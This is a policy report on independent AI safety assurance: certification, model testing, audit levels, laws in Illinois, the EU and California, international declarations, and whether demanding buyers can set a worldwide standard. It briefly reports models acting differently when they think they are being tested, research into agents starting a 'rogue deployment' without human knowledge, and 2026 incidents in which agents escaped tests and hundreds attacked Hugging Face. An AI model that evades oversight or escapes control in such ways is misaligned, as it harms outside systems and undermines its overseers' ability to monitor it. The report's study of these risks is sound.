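# Where demand for AI safety assurance lies, and whether a minority of buyers can set a worldwide standard

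## What third-party AI assurance is and how one buyer's demand can affect others

AI assurance means assessing an AI system, or the company behind it, and telling other people how far they can trust it. A developer can assess its own products, and so can a firm that uses them. In third-party assurance, a body independent of both the developer and the buyer makes the assessment. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers all three kinds of provider and describes third-party firms as a relatively small share of the British assurance market.

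Most buyers of AI do not ask for an outside check, but the few who do may affect what everyone else gets. Suppose a health ministry, a bank and an insurer refuse to buy access to a new model until an outside assessor has examined the company that built it, while several thousand other customers sign up without asking for anything. The seller is a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds models at or near the highest level of capability available. It could put everything it sells through the examination, since it has to hold one anyway. It could also keep a specially checked version for the three customers who insisted, or give up their business. The outcome depends heavily on what the three asked for, because sellers use the word "assurance" for things that have little in common.

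### What each kind of check examines

One product on the market is a certificate, an assessor's formal statement that a company or product meets a named standard. For AI companies, the relevant standard is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation sets up, runs, monitors and improves its governance of the AI it develops or uses. CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?* describes 38 controls under nine objectives, from which the organisation selects through a Statement of Applicability. CyberSaint is a vendor and has an interest in promoting the certificate, but it states clearly that the standard governs the management of AI and not the safety of any individual model. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* similarly contrasts the standard with the European Union's AI Act, which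 targets the development and deployment of particular systems.

A national accreditation body assesses whether certifiers are competent and impartial, using criteria from ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard from 2025. According to iTeh Standards, a standards catalogue, these include rules on how long an audit should take, on follow-up audits, and on when a certifier should suspend or withdraw a certificate. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page describes the company as the first certifier that UKAS, the British accreditation service, accredited for this work. BSI also holds a Dutch accreditation. These checks make it easy to use the same management-system certificate with different buyers, but buyers learn little from it about how a model behaves.

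That requires testing the model or the application built on it. BSI also sells this kind of testing, which examines an application's algorithms, models and datasets to see whether the application performs as intended. Testers of frontier models usually give the system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these covered deception, long autonomous tasks, planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking. Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies whether models covertly pursue their own aims, lists on its *Scheming research* page a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage.

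These tests get much closer to what a worried buyer cares about, but they have limits. One is that evaluators may get too little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, five business days with the model Astra before release, but SecureBio got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such work, puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at 20 business days or more. A more serious limit is that the model may behave differently in a test. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, that held the tasks constant and varied who the model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but the model tended to answer more cautiously when it took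 the user for an employee of an AI laboratory.

The widest kind of check takes the whole company as its object. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the case for it by way of what they call abstraction errors, in which an assessor is right about the part and wrong about the whole. There are several ways to commit one:

- A developer seldom runs a single model. It keeps research models for internal use, previews for partners and versions tuned for particular customers, so a clean result on the flagship can sit beside a riskier system that nobody examined.
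- Settings change after the test. A new tool or a looser filter can make the old result misleading even though the underlying model is the same.
- Safe parts can add up to an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in an isolated chat may still help with it when other software chains many calls together.
- A company may guard its public interface well and its stored model weights, the numbers that make up the model, badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards.

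If the assessor examines only the version that the health ministry and its two allies buy, the thousands of other customers learn nothing about their own versions. An audit of the company is harder to confine to one version, because it covers security, the internal use of models and release decisions, which affect every version.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an early attempt at a company-level check. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, obtained access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how each company used and monitored AI internally. It asked whether AI agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust. Testing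 a single model could not have answered this question, because the answer depends as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. METR acknowledged that any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the disclosure of its information, and that all of them could have non-public details removed.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits of the same company can differ greatly in how thorough they are. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be and which assumptions nobody has tested.

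| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between paper and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
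| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to model internals, company records, staff interviews | Negligence; policies that staff do not follow; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
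| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The important difference is between the second level and the third. At the first two levels, an auditor can catch mistakes and sloppiness but will probably not catch a company that sets out to deceive. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements and might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion is useful, but it is soon outdated and covers little of the rest of the company. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. She might repeat the company's own capability tests, confirm that staff followed the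 release procedure for this deployment, and check that the model she is testing is the one customers are using.

An AAL-3 audit covers the whole company. The auditor tracks the use of computing power closely enough to say that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size, and someone other than the company must pay her. Brundage and colleagues think that a very sceptical party still would not rely on the result when the stakes are very high. AAL-4, which is meant for that party, is modelled on arms control treaty verification. One use they have in mind is checking an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

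They call only AAL-1 of the four levels achievable at the time of writing, and they recommend it as the floor for frontier AI generally. Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers is AAL-2, which first needed better protection for company secrets and more standardised methods. The two upper levels were not yet feasible, and the dates in the table assume that significant investment begins soon. They estimate that an engagement would cost perhaps $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year above that, though they describe these figures as rough.

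The scale is a proposal, and Krywko found in September 2026 that the field still had no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. If a buyer asks only for "an independent audit", a developer could therefore meet that demand with a few weeks of testing on one system, and the buyer would have no grounds for complaint.

### Who asks, who pays and who relies on the result

A house buyer who hires a surveyor asks for the inspection, pays for it and acts on the result. With frontier AI, three different parties often fill these roles. The requester calls for the assessment or makes it a condition, the payer covers the cost, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision.

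The roles are split between different parties because the developer holds the evidence. A bank cannot read a developer's training logs itself. The developer has to give the assessor access, and sometimes it also funds the work, which creates a conflict of interest. There are many relying parties. Brundage and colleagues name users, policymakers, investors and insurers, and point out that one credible audit can spare each of them from attempting its own. An insurer could offer better terms to a business that builds on an audited model. A buyer who neither requested nor paid for the audit can also read the published findings.

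A pilot from November 2026 shows how complicated this can get. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, another AI research laboratory, would each work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its own assessment. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They take no fee, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings. The public version leaves out results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request the removal of confidential material from it. On the January scale, this looks nearer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2 because the stay is short and the material is selected,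 although the access to safety documents goes somewhat beyond AAL-1.

No customer in that account made the assessment a condition of purchase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as tying the work to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that six technology companies signed in September 2026. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

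When no outside requester sets the terms of an assessment, the developer tends to set them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix findings before publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI approves members of some assessment teams and can choose which employees they speak to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators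 and that only a legal mandate would change this. A large customer that won't sign without an assessment also has some bargaining power, which it can use to set the assessment's scope, access and level.

### How a demand can travel

Demand from a few buyers can affect others in three ways. A developer may apply one standard everywhere, typically because running two versions costs more than it saves. When the standard began as an EU rule, this is called the de facto "Brussels Effect". Other governments may also copy the rule into their own law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out its frontier AI law to matter well beyond the state. Finally, buyers may pass the requirement to their suppliers. This tends to push it towards the frontier developer because, as Brundage and colleagues argue, an audit of a company building on a frontier model is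 fully credible only if someone has audited that model.

People disagree about how far these routes can spread a standard. Some think a single demanding jurisdiction can set the standard for everyone if developers want its market badly enough. Others expect large buyers and insurers to achieve through contracts what legislators cannot. Others think the developer's home government decides, whatever customers and regulators abroad ask for. And some expect the standards to stay local, with developers meeting them only for the buyers who insist.

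## Where the demand is, by country and by type of buyer

A standard's reach depends first on how many governments and buyers insist on it, and few governments do. Illinois is so far the only American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. The European Union has postponed its mandatory checks on high-risk uses of AI, and in most cases the maker can carry them out itself. Elsewhere, much of the apparent demand consists of joint statements, expert recommendations, and laws that determine who may work as an auditor but don't require any developer to hire one.

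### What the law requires

The table covers only duties already in legislation, not promises or proposals. The EU calls its check a conformity assessment, which means showing that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale.

| Jurisdiction | Who must be assessed | By whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | An independent third party, every year | 1 January 2028 |
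| EU, listed high-risk uses | Makers of systems for uses such as hiring or credit scoring | Usually the maker; an outside body for some biometric systems | 2 December 2027 |
| EU, AI in regulated products | Makers of products such as medical devices | An outside body where product law already calls for one | 2 August 2028 |
| China | Public generative AI services that could sway public opinion | The provider, which files its assessment with the state | August 2023 |
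| California | Nobody | Auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with state law | 1 January 2029, for the auditors |
| New York | Nobody; developers have disclosure duties | – | – |
| United States, federal | No general duty | – | – |
| UK | No general duty; existing regulators apply their own rules | – | – |
| South Korea | Nobody; the law encourages certification of high-impact AI | – | – |
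| Japan, Singapore | No general duty | – | – |

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Most of its requirements apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also describes a revenue test. A company that meets both tests must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. The law also governs the auditor's access and how results are reported, retained and published, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Illinois lawmakers took most of the law's other provisions from California and New York, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither of those states requires an audit.

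Much of what an Illinois developer must comply with is a safety framework it writes itself, so an auditor could confirm that the developer follows its framework without judging whether the framework is any good. Even this narrower audit probably needs something like AAL-2 on the scale Brundage and colleagues propose to be of much use, because an AAL-1 auditor tends to miss differences between what a company writes and what it does.

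The penalties are small for companies of this size, and embarrassment may well be the stronger deterrent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues price AAL-2 at $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in penalties than the audit would have cost.

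Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a de facto national standard, because their laws largely agree and developers operate in all three states. This is plausible for publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents, which all three states require, but much less so for third-party assessment, which only Illinois requires. Illinois has yet to receive its first audit, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the delay gives developers time to build their compliance programmes and fit them to the other two laws.

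The EU's high-risk rules cover many more companies than the Illinois law does, but they create less demand for outside assessors than their reputation suggests, because Article 43 of the AI Act lets makers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, reports that some of the most demanding duties have been postponed to 2027 and 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the exact dates in the table.

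These duties also fall on whoever sells the finished system. If a software firm builds a credit-scoring tool on a frontier model, the firm has to assess the tool, but the frontier developer does not have to put its model through the same assessment. Separate EU rules cover general-purpose models, and providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

California has provided for auditors before requiring audits. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required third-party safety audits of the largest developers. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as a compromise that requires transparency instead. On 9 September 2026 he signed two laws about auditors.

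AB 1405 requires California to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from that day nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a laboratory that tests a model for deception at the developer's invitation might fall outside it. Registered auditors may not take on a client in which they have a financial interest, or negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it.

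SB 813 adds an optional higher grade, the independent verification organisation (IVO). Assessors can apply for it if they demonstrate expertise in AI risk. The state originally had until 1 January 2028 to set up the scheme, but Newsom shortened the timetable in an executive order on 18 September. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 1 May 2027 for the IVO criteria and 1 December 2027 for key work on the register.

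Neither law obliges a developer to do anything. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed amendments of 24 August that made this clear, and argued that impact assessments and risk management programmes can secure responsible conduct without the problems it associates with third-party audits. An early version of the bill, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves alongside the final one, offered developers a much stronger incentive. If a state-approved body had certified a developer's model, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and anyone suing it would have had to overturn that presumption. Under the law as signed, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq (2026), a publisher of legal briefings, calls the exact meaning of that phrase unclear. A cautious company might still pay for an audit, but its lawyers could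 not tell it how much legal protection the audit would provide.

Other American states are further behind. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state might license auditors. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition says it expects a bill in early 2027. That forecast may be optimistic, since the coalition campaigns for such laws and helped with the Illinois and California bills.

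Outside the United States and the EU, the governments with the most AI expertise have mostly avoided imposing a general duty to obtain safety assurance. CEPA describes Britain as relying on existing regulators, Japan as having passed a law to promote AI, and Singapore as favouring voluntary governance and testing. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, asks providers of high-impact AI to try to obtain certification but does not require it. Under interim measures from 2023, China requires providers of public generative AI services to complete a security assessment. The result goes to the authorities, who are concerned with political content as well as safety, and a foreign buyer would learn little from it.

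### What governments have announced

Demand would grow a lot if governments did what they have recently called for. California has the most detailed plan, which Governor Newsom published on 18 November 2026 as recommendations from a four-person expert panel (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Illinois will ask for an annual check on compliance, while California's plan would also have outsiders test the models.

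CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also wants the state to license IVOs, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or competence, and consider assigning evaluations to them directly. At present, developers usually choose their own assessors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they will be invited back.

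None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them. CalMatters quotes Becerra as promising quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers, which are other parts of the package. Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation, so at least one developer does not seem to oppose the general idea.

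The largest international show of support is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 political leaders behind it at the launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. The leaders want developers to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and they want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification.

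The text does not bind its signatories. It creates no agency or testing regime, and it does not specify the level of capability at which anyone would have to act. A leader can sign it without changing any domestic rules. Singapore's prime minister, for example, signed it, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* quotes him on the need for international cooperation, but Singapore's own regime remains voluntary.

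The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, so support for compulsory outside evaluation is strongest among governments that would have to impose it on other countries' companies.

Some of those companies signed a second declaration, the "Paris call for AI safety and security" of 9 November, which was the first of the two to include developers. Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands also signed, and four of these six had already signed in September. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, and that they agreed to allow some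 independent testing of their models. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

*International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) counts only seven companies. It reports that the evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that a public directory would collect the non-sensitive results. The directory would help buyers who cannot afford their own assessment. But the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions, and "some" independent testing could mean only an AAL-1 assessment.

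Britain and Canada have taken a more technical route. They renewed their partnership on AI security in October. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) reprints their plan to develop interoperable security standards that would help sound practices gain recognition and wide use. So far the two governments have only agreed to work on the standards. If that work ever led each country to accept assessments made in the other, a developer could satisfy both governments with one audit, making compliance cheaper and harder to refuse.

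### What companies and public bodies ask for when they buy

The clearest sign of demand where no law applies is the spread of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management-system standard. CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certificate holders, though some certificates cover only part of a company's AI operations. It says that certification reassures nervous corporate customers. These companies probably would not all have gone through the same audit if no customer cared about the result.

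Counting certificates would overstate how many customers had asked for one, because a company may also want the certificate for internal reasons. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London firm that makes AI video, for example, told CEPA that standards had given his company structure for managing risk, privacy and security. The outside check with the widest commercial appeal also seems to be one of the least informative about whether a model is dangerous.

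BSI names the UK, the United States, China, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany as key markets for its accredited certification. BSI sells the certificates, so this is best read as a list of places where it expects customers. It expects companies to pay for audits even in the UK and Japan, which impose no general duty to be assessed, and in the United States, which imposes none at the federal level.

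The law can also make a voluntary certificate more valuable. California must design its IVO scheme so that companies do not repeat earlier work, and Mondaq expects an existing ISO/IEC 42001 audit to count towards the new requirements once someone has checked it for gaps. In Europe, CEPA expects companies to hold the ISO certificate and also follow a new European standard for quality management in high-risk systems. Once the Commission formally recognises that standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the relevant part of the AI Act. Large companies can afford this overlap, but small vendors may struggle to pay for two sets of consultants and auditors.

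Public bodies are potentially more demanding customers, because they can write a condition into every contract. In March 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom gave state agencies 120 days to propose new certifications for AI companies that want to do business with the state (Fredly, 2026, *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse*). The aim was to make vendors adopt policies against the misuse of their technology. In public contracting, though, a "certification" is often a declaration that the vendor signs itself, so the order does not necessarily create work for outside assessors.

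The same order shows that California is willing to disagree with the federal government about which companies to trust. It directs the state's chief information security officer to review federal decisions that label a company a supply-chain risk (California Governor's Office, 2026). If the officer finds a label improper, state agencies will receive guidance on how to continue buying from that company.

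Investors are another possible source of demand. A law firm's article on Mondaq advises them to ask whether a company has had a covered audit, what the auditor found and how the company fixed it, and to follow up if there is no audit record. Many investors may not follow this advice. Insurers have similar reasons to ask, though the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, thinks they can't yet drive the market.

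### How the map compares with where the users are

A developer deciding whether to satisfy a demanding buyer will want to know how much business it could lose by refusing. Revenue by country would be the best guide. Web traffic is a rougher one, and it suggests that many users live in countries that demand very little assurance. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the Partnership on AI, reports that 16% of ChatGPT's visitors come from India, a share that only the United States exceeds, and that Brazil ranks third with 5.8%.

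The two largest user countries, the United States and India, did not join the September call for independent evaluation. Within the United States, only Illinois imposes a binding audit duty on frontier developers. If every visitor counted equally, the jurisdictions that demand assurance would look like a small minority.

These traffic figures, however, are better evidence of who is exposed to the models than of who can bargain over them. They cover a single product and count free users the same as paying ones, and they may leave out a bank that gives a model to its whole staff through its own software. Corporate customers in rich countries probably matter more to developers than their share of visits suggests, and they are the customers for whom companies obtain ISO certificates.

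On exposure they are quite striking. Dias compares public money for AI safety in different countries, and the gap is very large:

- The AI safety institutes of the United States, the UK, the EU and Canada received $82 million, $65 million, $51 million and $36.5 million in 2025.
- Brazil's initial allocation for trust and safety was about $7 million.
- India's was about $2 million, a fortieth of the American figure.

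The budgets may not cover the same activities, so the exact ratios mean little. But even after a generous correction, India would have far less capacity to check the models than its number of users would justify.

### Why large user markets ask for so little

Dias interviewed 20 assurance practitioners working in East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa, and also drew on desk research and consultations. The interviewees came from civil society, universities and assurance firms. They know the field, but they all want more assurance and see buyers from the outside, so their account of why buyers hold back is partial.

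Demand for AI safety assurance is low in developing countries partly because most have no AI law that requires assessment, and many of their policymakers see regulation as an obstacle to adopting the technology. They also have few AI developers who might seek a certificate voluntarily. One interviewee said that the companies in these countries that do carry out assurance are mainly those with international clients, and that they do so because of rules in richer countries, such as the EU's AI Act. If this one person's observation holds more widely, some of the demand in developing countries comes from Europe through supply chains.

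Governments also have reason to fear retaliation if they ask for assurance. American officials have strongly objected to the AI Act's rules for foreign companies, and Dias describes threats of tariffs and other trade measures against the EU. A country that depends on foreign aid could expect similar treatment and would be less able to withstand it. This may be why a joint statement appeals to countries such as Kenya and South Africa, which both signed the September call. Retaliating against more than 20 signatories at once for a text with no legal force would make little sense. Governments also have more urgent uses for public money. Dias observes that in the poorest countries, hunger and ethnic violence naturally come before AI assurance.

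Cost is the most concrete obstacle. Researchers at Stanford University used HELM, a large set of tests, to evaluate 30 models in 42 scenarios. They spent $38,001 on access to the closed models, and running the open ones took an estimated 19,500 hours on graphics processors. The access fees equal almost 2% of India's initial allocation. The United States has 75% of the world's clusters of such processors, and renting the most powerful ones from Google's cloud service costs about $64,000 a month. Skilled people are also scarce, and many leave for better-paid work abroad. One interviewee said that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the staff and money to take on ISO/IEC 42001.

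These are mostly reasons why a country would struggle to supply assessments, and it could still want them. If supply were the only problem, India could rely for free on tests that a British or American assessor had already done. That would work reasonably well for some risks. A model that helps people attack computer networks is dangerous in Delhi for much the same reasons as in London.

Audits commissioned by European or American buyers work badly for risks specific to other countries or languages, because they will rarely test for them unless somebody asks. Caste is a common ground of discrimination in India, but the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a widely used test of bias, leaves it out. To make an Indian version, evaluators had to revise the existing questions by hand, removing, changing or adding to them, and annotators then checked that the questions made sense in India. The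 team also translated them into seven Indian languages, had human translators verify the result, and devised new measures, all before running any experiments. English-language tests can also miss failures that occur only in other languages, and fewer than 20% of the world's people speak English.

Developing countries also have little say in what the standards contain. A 2024 UN survey of seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the developing world, took part in none. If a few demanding buyers set a worldwide standard, these countries will receive one that others wrote with other users in mind.

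### What creates demand and what holds it back

Demand is thin in richer countries too. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* finds that buyers and developers generally underuse independent assurance, and it attributes the existing demand to regulation, liability and market expectations.

Regulation, liability and market expectations all create demand for assurance already, but with very different force. Regulation is the strongest, because a developer covered by the Illinois law cannot skip an audit it considers poor value. Liability is weaker. Under California's SB 813, an audit may help a company that is sued, but the company has to judge in advance how likely a lawsuit is and how much weight a court would give the audit. Market expectations are why cloud companies and developers now hold certificates. They can create demand even in countries with no AI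 law, but the resulting checks are only as rigorous as customers know to ask for.

The Partnership on AI finds that many organisations lack that knowledge. They do not appreciate the risks of the AI they use, or how an outside assessment could reduce them. A hospital that has never considered how its diagnostic software might fail is unlikely to pay someone to find out. The quality of the assessors is another problem, since demand should rise as buyers gain better reasons to trust them. California's register and IVO scheme are meant to supply those reasons. They might increase demand without any audit mandate, but the deadlines run into late 2027, so the effect will be slow to appear.

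Insurance offers limited immediate help. Insurers need reliable assessments to price AI risk, so they depend on the assurance industry they are supposed to encourage. The Partnership on AI expects insurance to eventually increase the use of independent assessors, mainly for risks that could lead to legal liability.

The hardest obstacle is that assessors often cannot access the systems, components and documents they need. This limits what they can report, and a limited report gives a buyer little reason to pay for another. Developers have little commercial reason to grant access while so few customers insist on it. Pressure from purchasers and the public could change this, but the Partnership on AI doubts that it will always be enough and thinks governments may have to secure access directly.

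## The view that a demanding jurisdiction can set the standard for all

A single large jurisdiction might be enough to change what frontier developers do everywhere. Suppose the EU requires outside experts to test a new model before it goes on sale there. The testers find that it gives useful help with cyberattacks, and the developer retrains it to be safer. Continuing to sell the old version in Canada would take extra work, so Canadian buyers get the safer one too, although they didn't ask for it and Canadian law hasn't changed. On this view, the EU can set the standard without allies or most of the world's users, as long as developers want to keep its market and its rule is awkward to follow in only one place.

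The idea comes from Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, whose book *The Brussels Effect* (2020) explains why companies often apply EU rules far outside the EU. She gives five conditions. The jurisdiction must have a large market and the capacity to write and enforce rules. Its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, because otherwise following them would change nothing abroad. They must target something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. The product must also be hard to divide, so that a company is worse off making one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

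### How well frontier AI fits the five conditions

The European market is probably large enough that AI developers would rather comply with its rules than leave. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) pointed out in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that the market is big and that multinational firms supply much of it. The second point matters because a firm that sold only in Europe would have no customers elsewhere to receive the European version. Most of the leading American developers have since signed the EU's Code of Practice, which they are unlikely to have done if they were ready to abandon the market, though this doesn't show how much more they would accept before leaving.

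The EU's rules are also stricter than American ones on outside testing, the point that matters most here. The Code requires outside evaluators to test the most advanced models before sale, which no American state requires. Even in Illinois, a developer could pass the compliance audit without any outsider testing its model. The EU has become less demanding in other areas, notably by postponing its rules for high-risk uses, but on Siegmann and Anderljung's account, a stricter part of the regime can have an effect abroad even if other parts are not stricter.

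Regulatory capacity is harder to judge. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* places its powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI. The office has a panel of scientists to advise it but lacks information. In summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and got into other companies' systems. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, admitted in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents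 are doing.

A second weakness is that the EU could export a procedure while leaving developers to decide what level of risk is acceptable. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the office enforces rules whose key terms, including "safe", still depend partly on the developers' own criteria. This is true of the Code, under which each signatory defines its own levels of risk and its own test for whether the risk is acceptable, though it has to justify both.

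A developer can't escape the duties by moving its head office from San Francisco to Singapore, because they apply to sales in the EU. To avoid them, it would have to give up its European customers. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that whether developers would leave depends partly on demand. If compliance made AI products much more expensive or much worse, European buyers might stop buying them, and the market would no longer be worth serving. Outside testing should have little effect on demand because, although it can delay a launch, it doesn't make the product worse.

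The condition holds much less well for unreleased models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches, and that some say it covers only models already on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Even on the official's reading, a developer could use its most capable model internally for months and mostly stay outside the rules. METR's 2026 study of four developers found some of the more worrying risks in such internal use.

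Divisibility is the least certain of the five, and much depends on whether two standards cost a developer more than one. Siegmann and Anderljung describe "early forking", where a company has to change something fundamental early in development and then maintain two separate technical systems. Retraining a model to refuse dangerous requests could be an example. An output filter or a later European launch date is much easier to confine to one region. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission has declined to say which versions of the models are available in the EU, so outsiders can't easily check whether Europeans get the same product as everyone else.

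### What Siegmann and Anderljung expected in 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung studied the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, years before the Act took effect. They tentatively concluded that parts of it would spread both de facto and de jure. They analysed the two separately because companies produce de facto spread, while legislators produce de jure spread.

A company faces two decisions. It must first decide whether to make a compliant product for Europe at all. If it does, it must decide whether to sell that product elsewhere too, and this turns on what a second, non-compliant version would save. The saving could be large. The Commission estimated that the proposed rules would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. But a second version needs its own development and upkeep. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore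 expected the answer to differ from product to product:

- They thought de facto spread particularly likely for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, certain legal software and some systems that sort people by biometric features.
- They thought it less likely for credit scoring and various government uses, because those markets are more regional.
- Among the requirements, they expected risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to travel best.

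They also thought the 2021 proposal might affect foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products, even though it did not class them as high-risk. A firm building a hiring tool for Europe would need the underlying model to support compliance, and the model's developer might find it simplest to build that support in for all customers.

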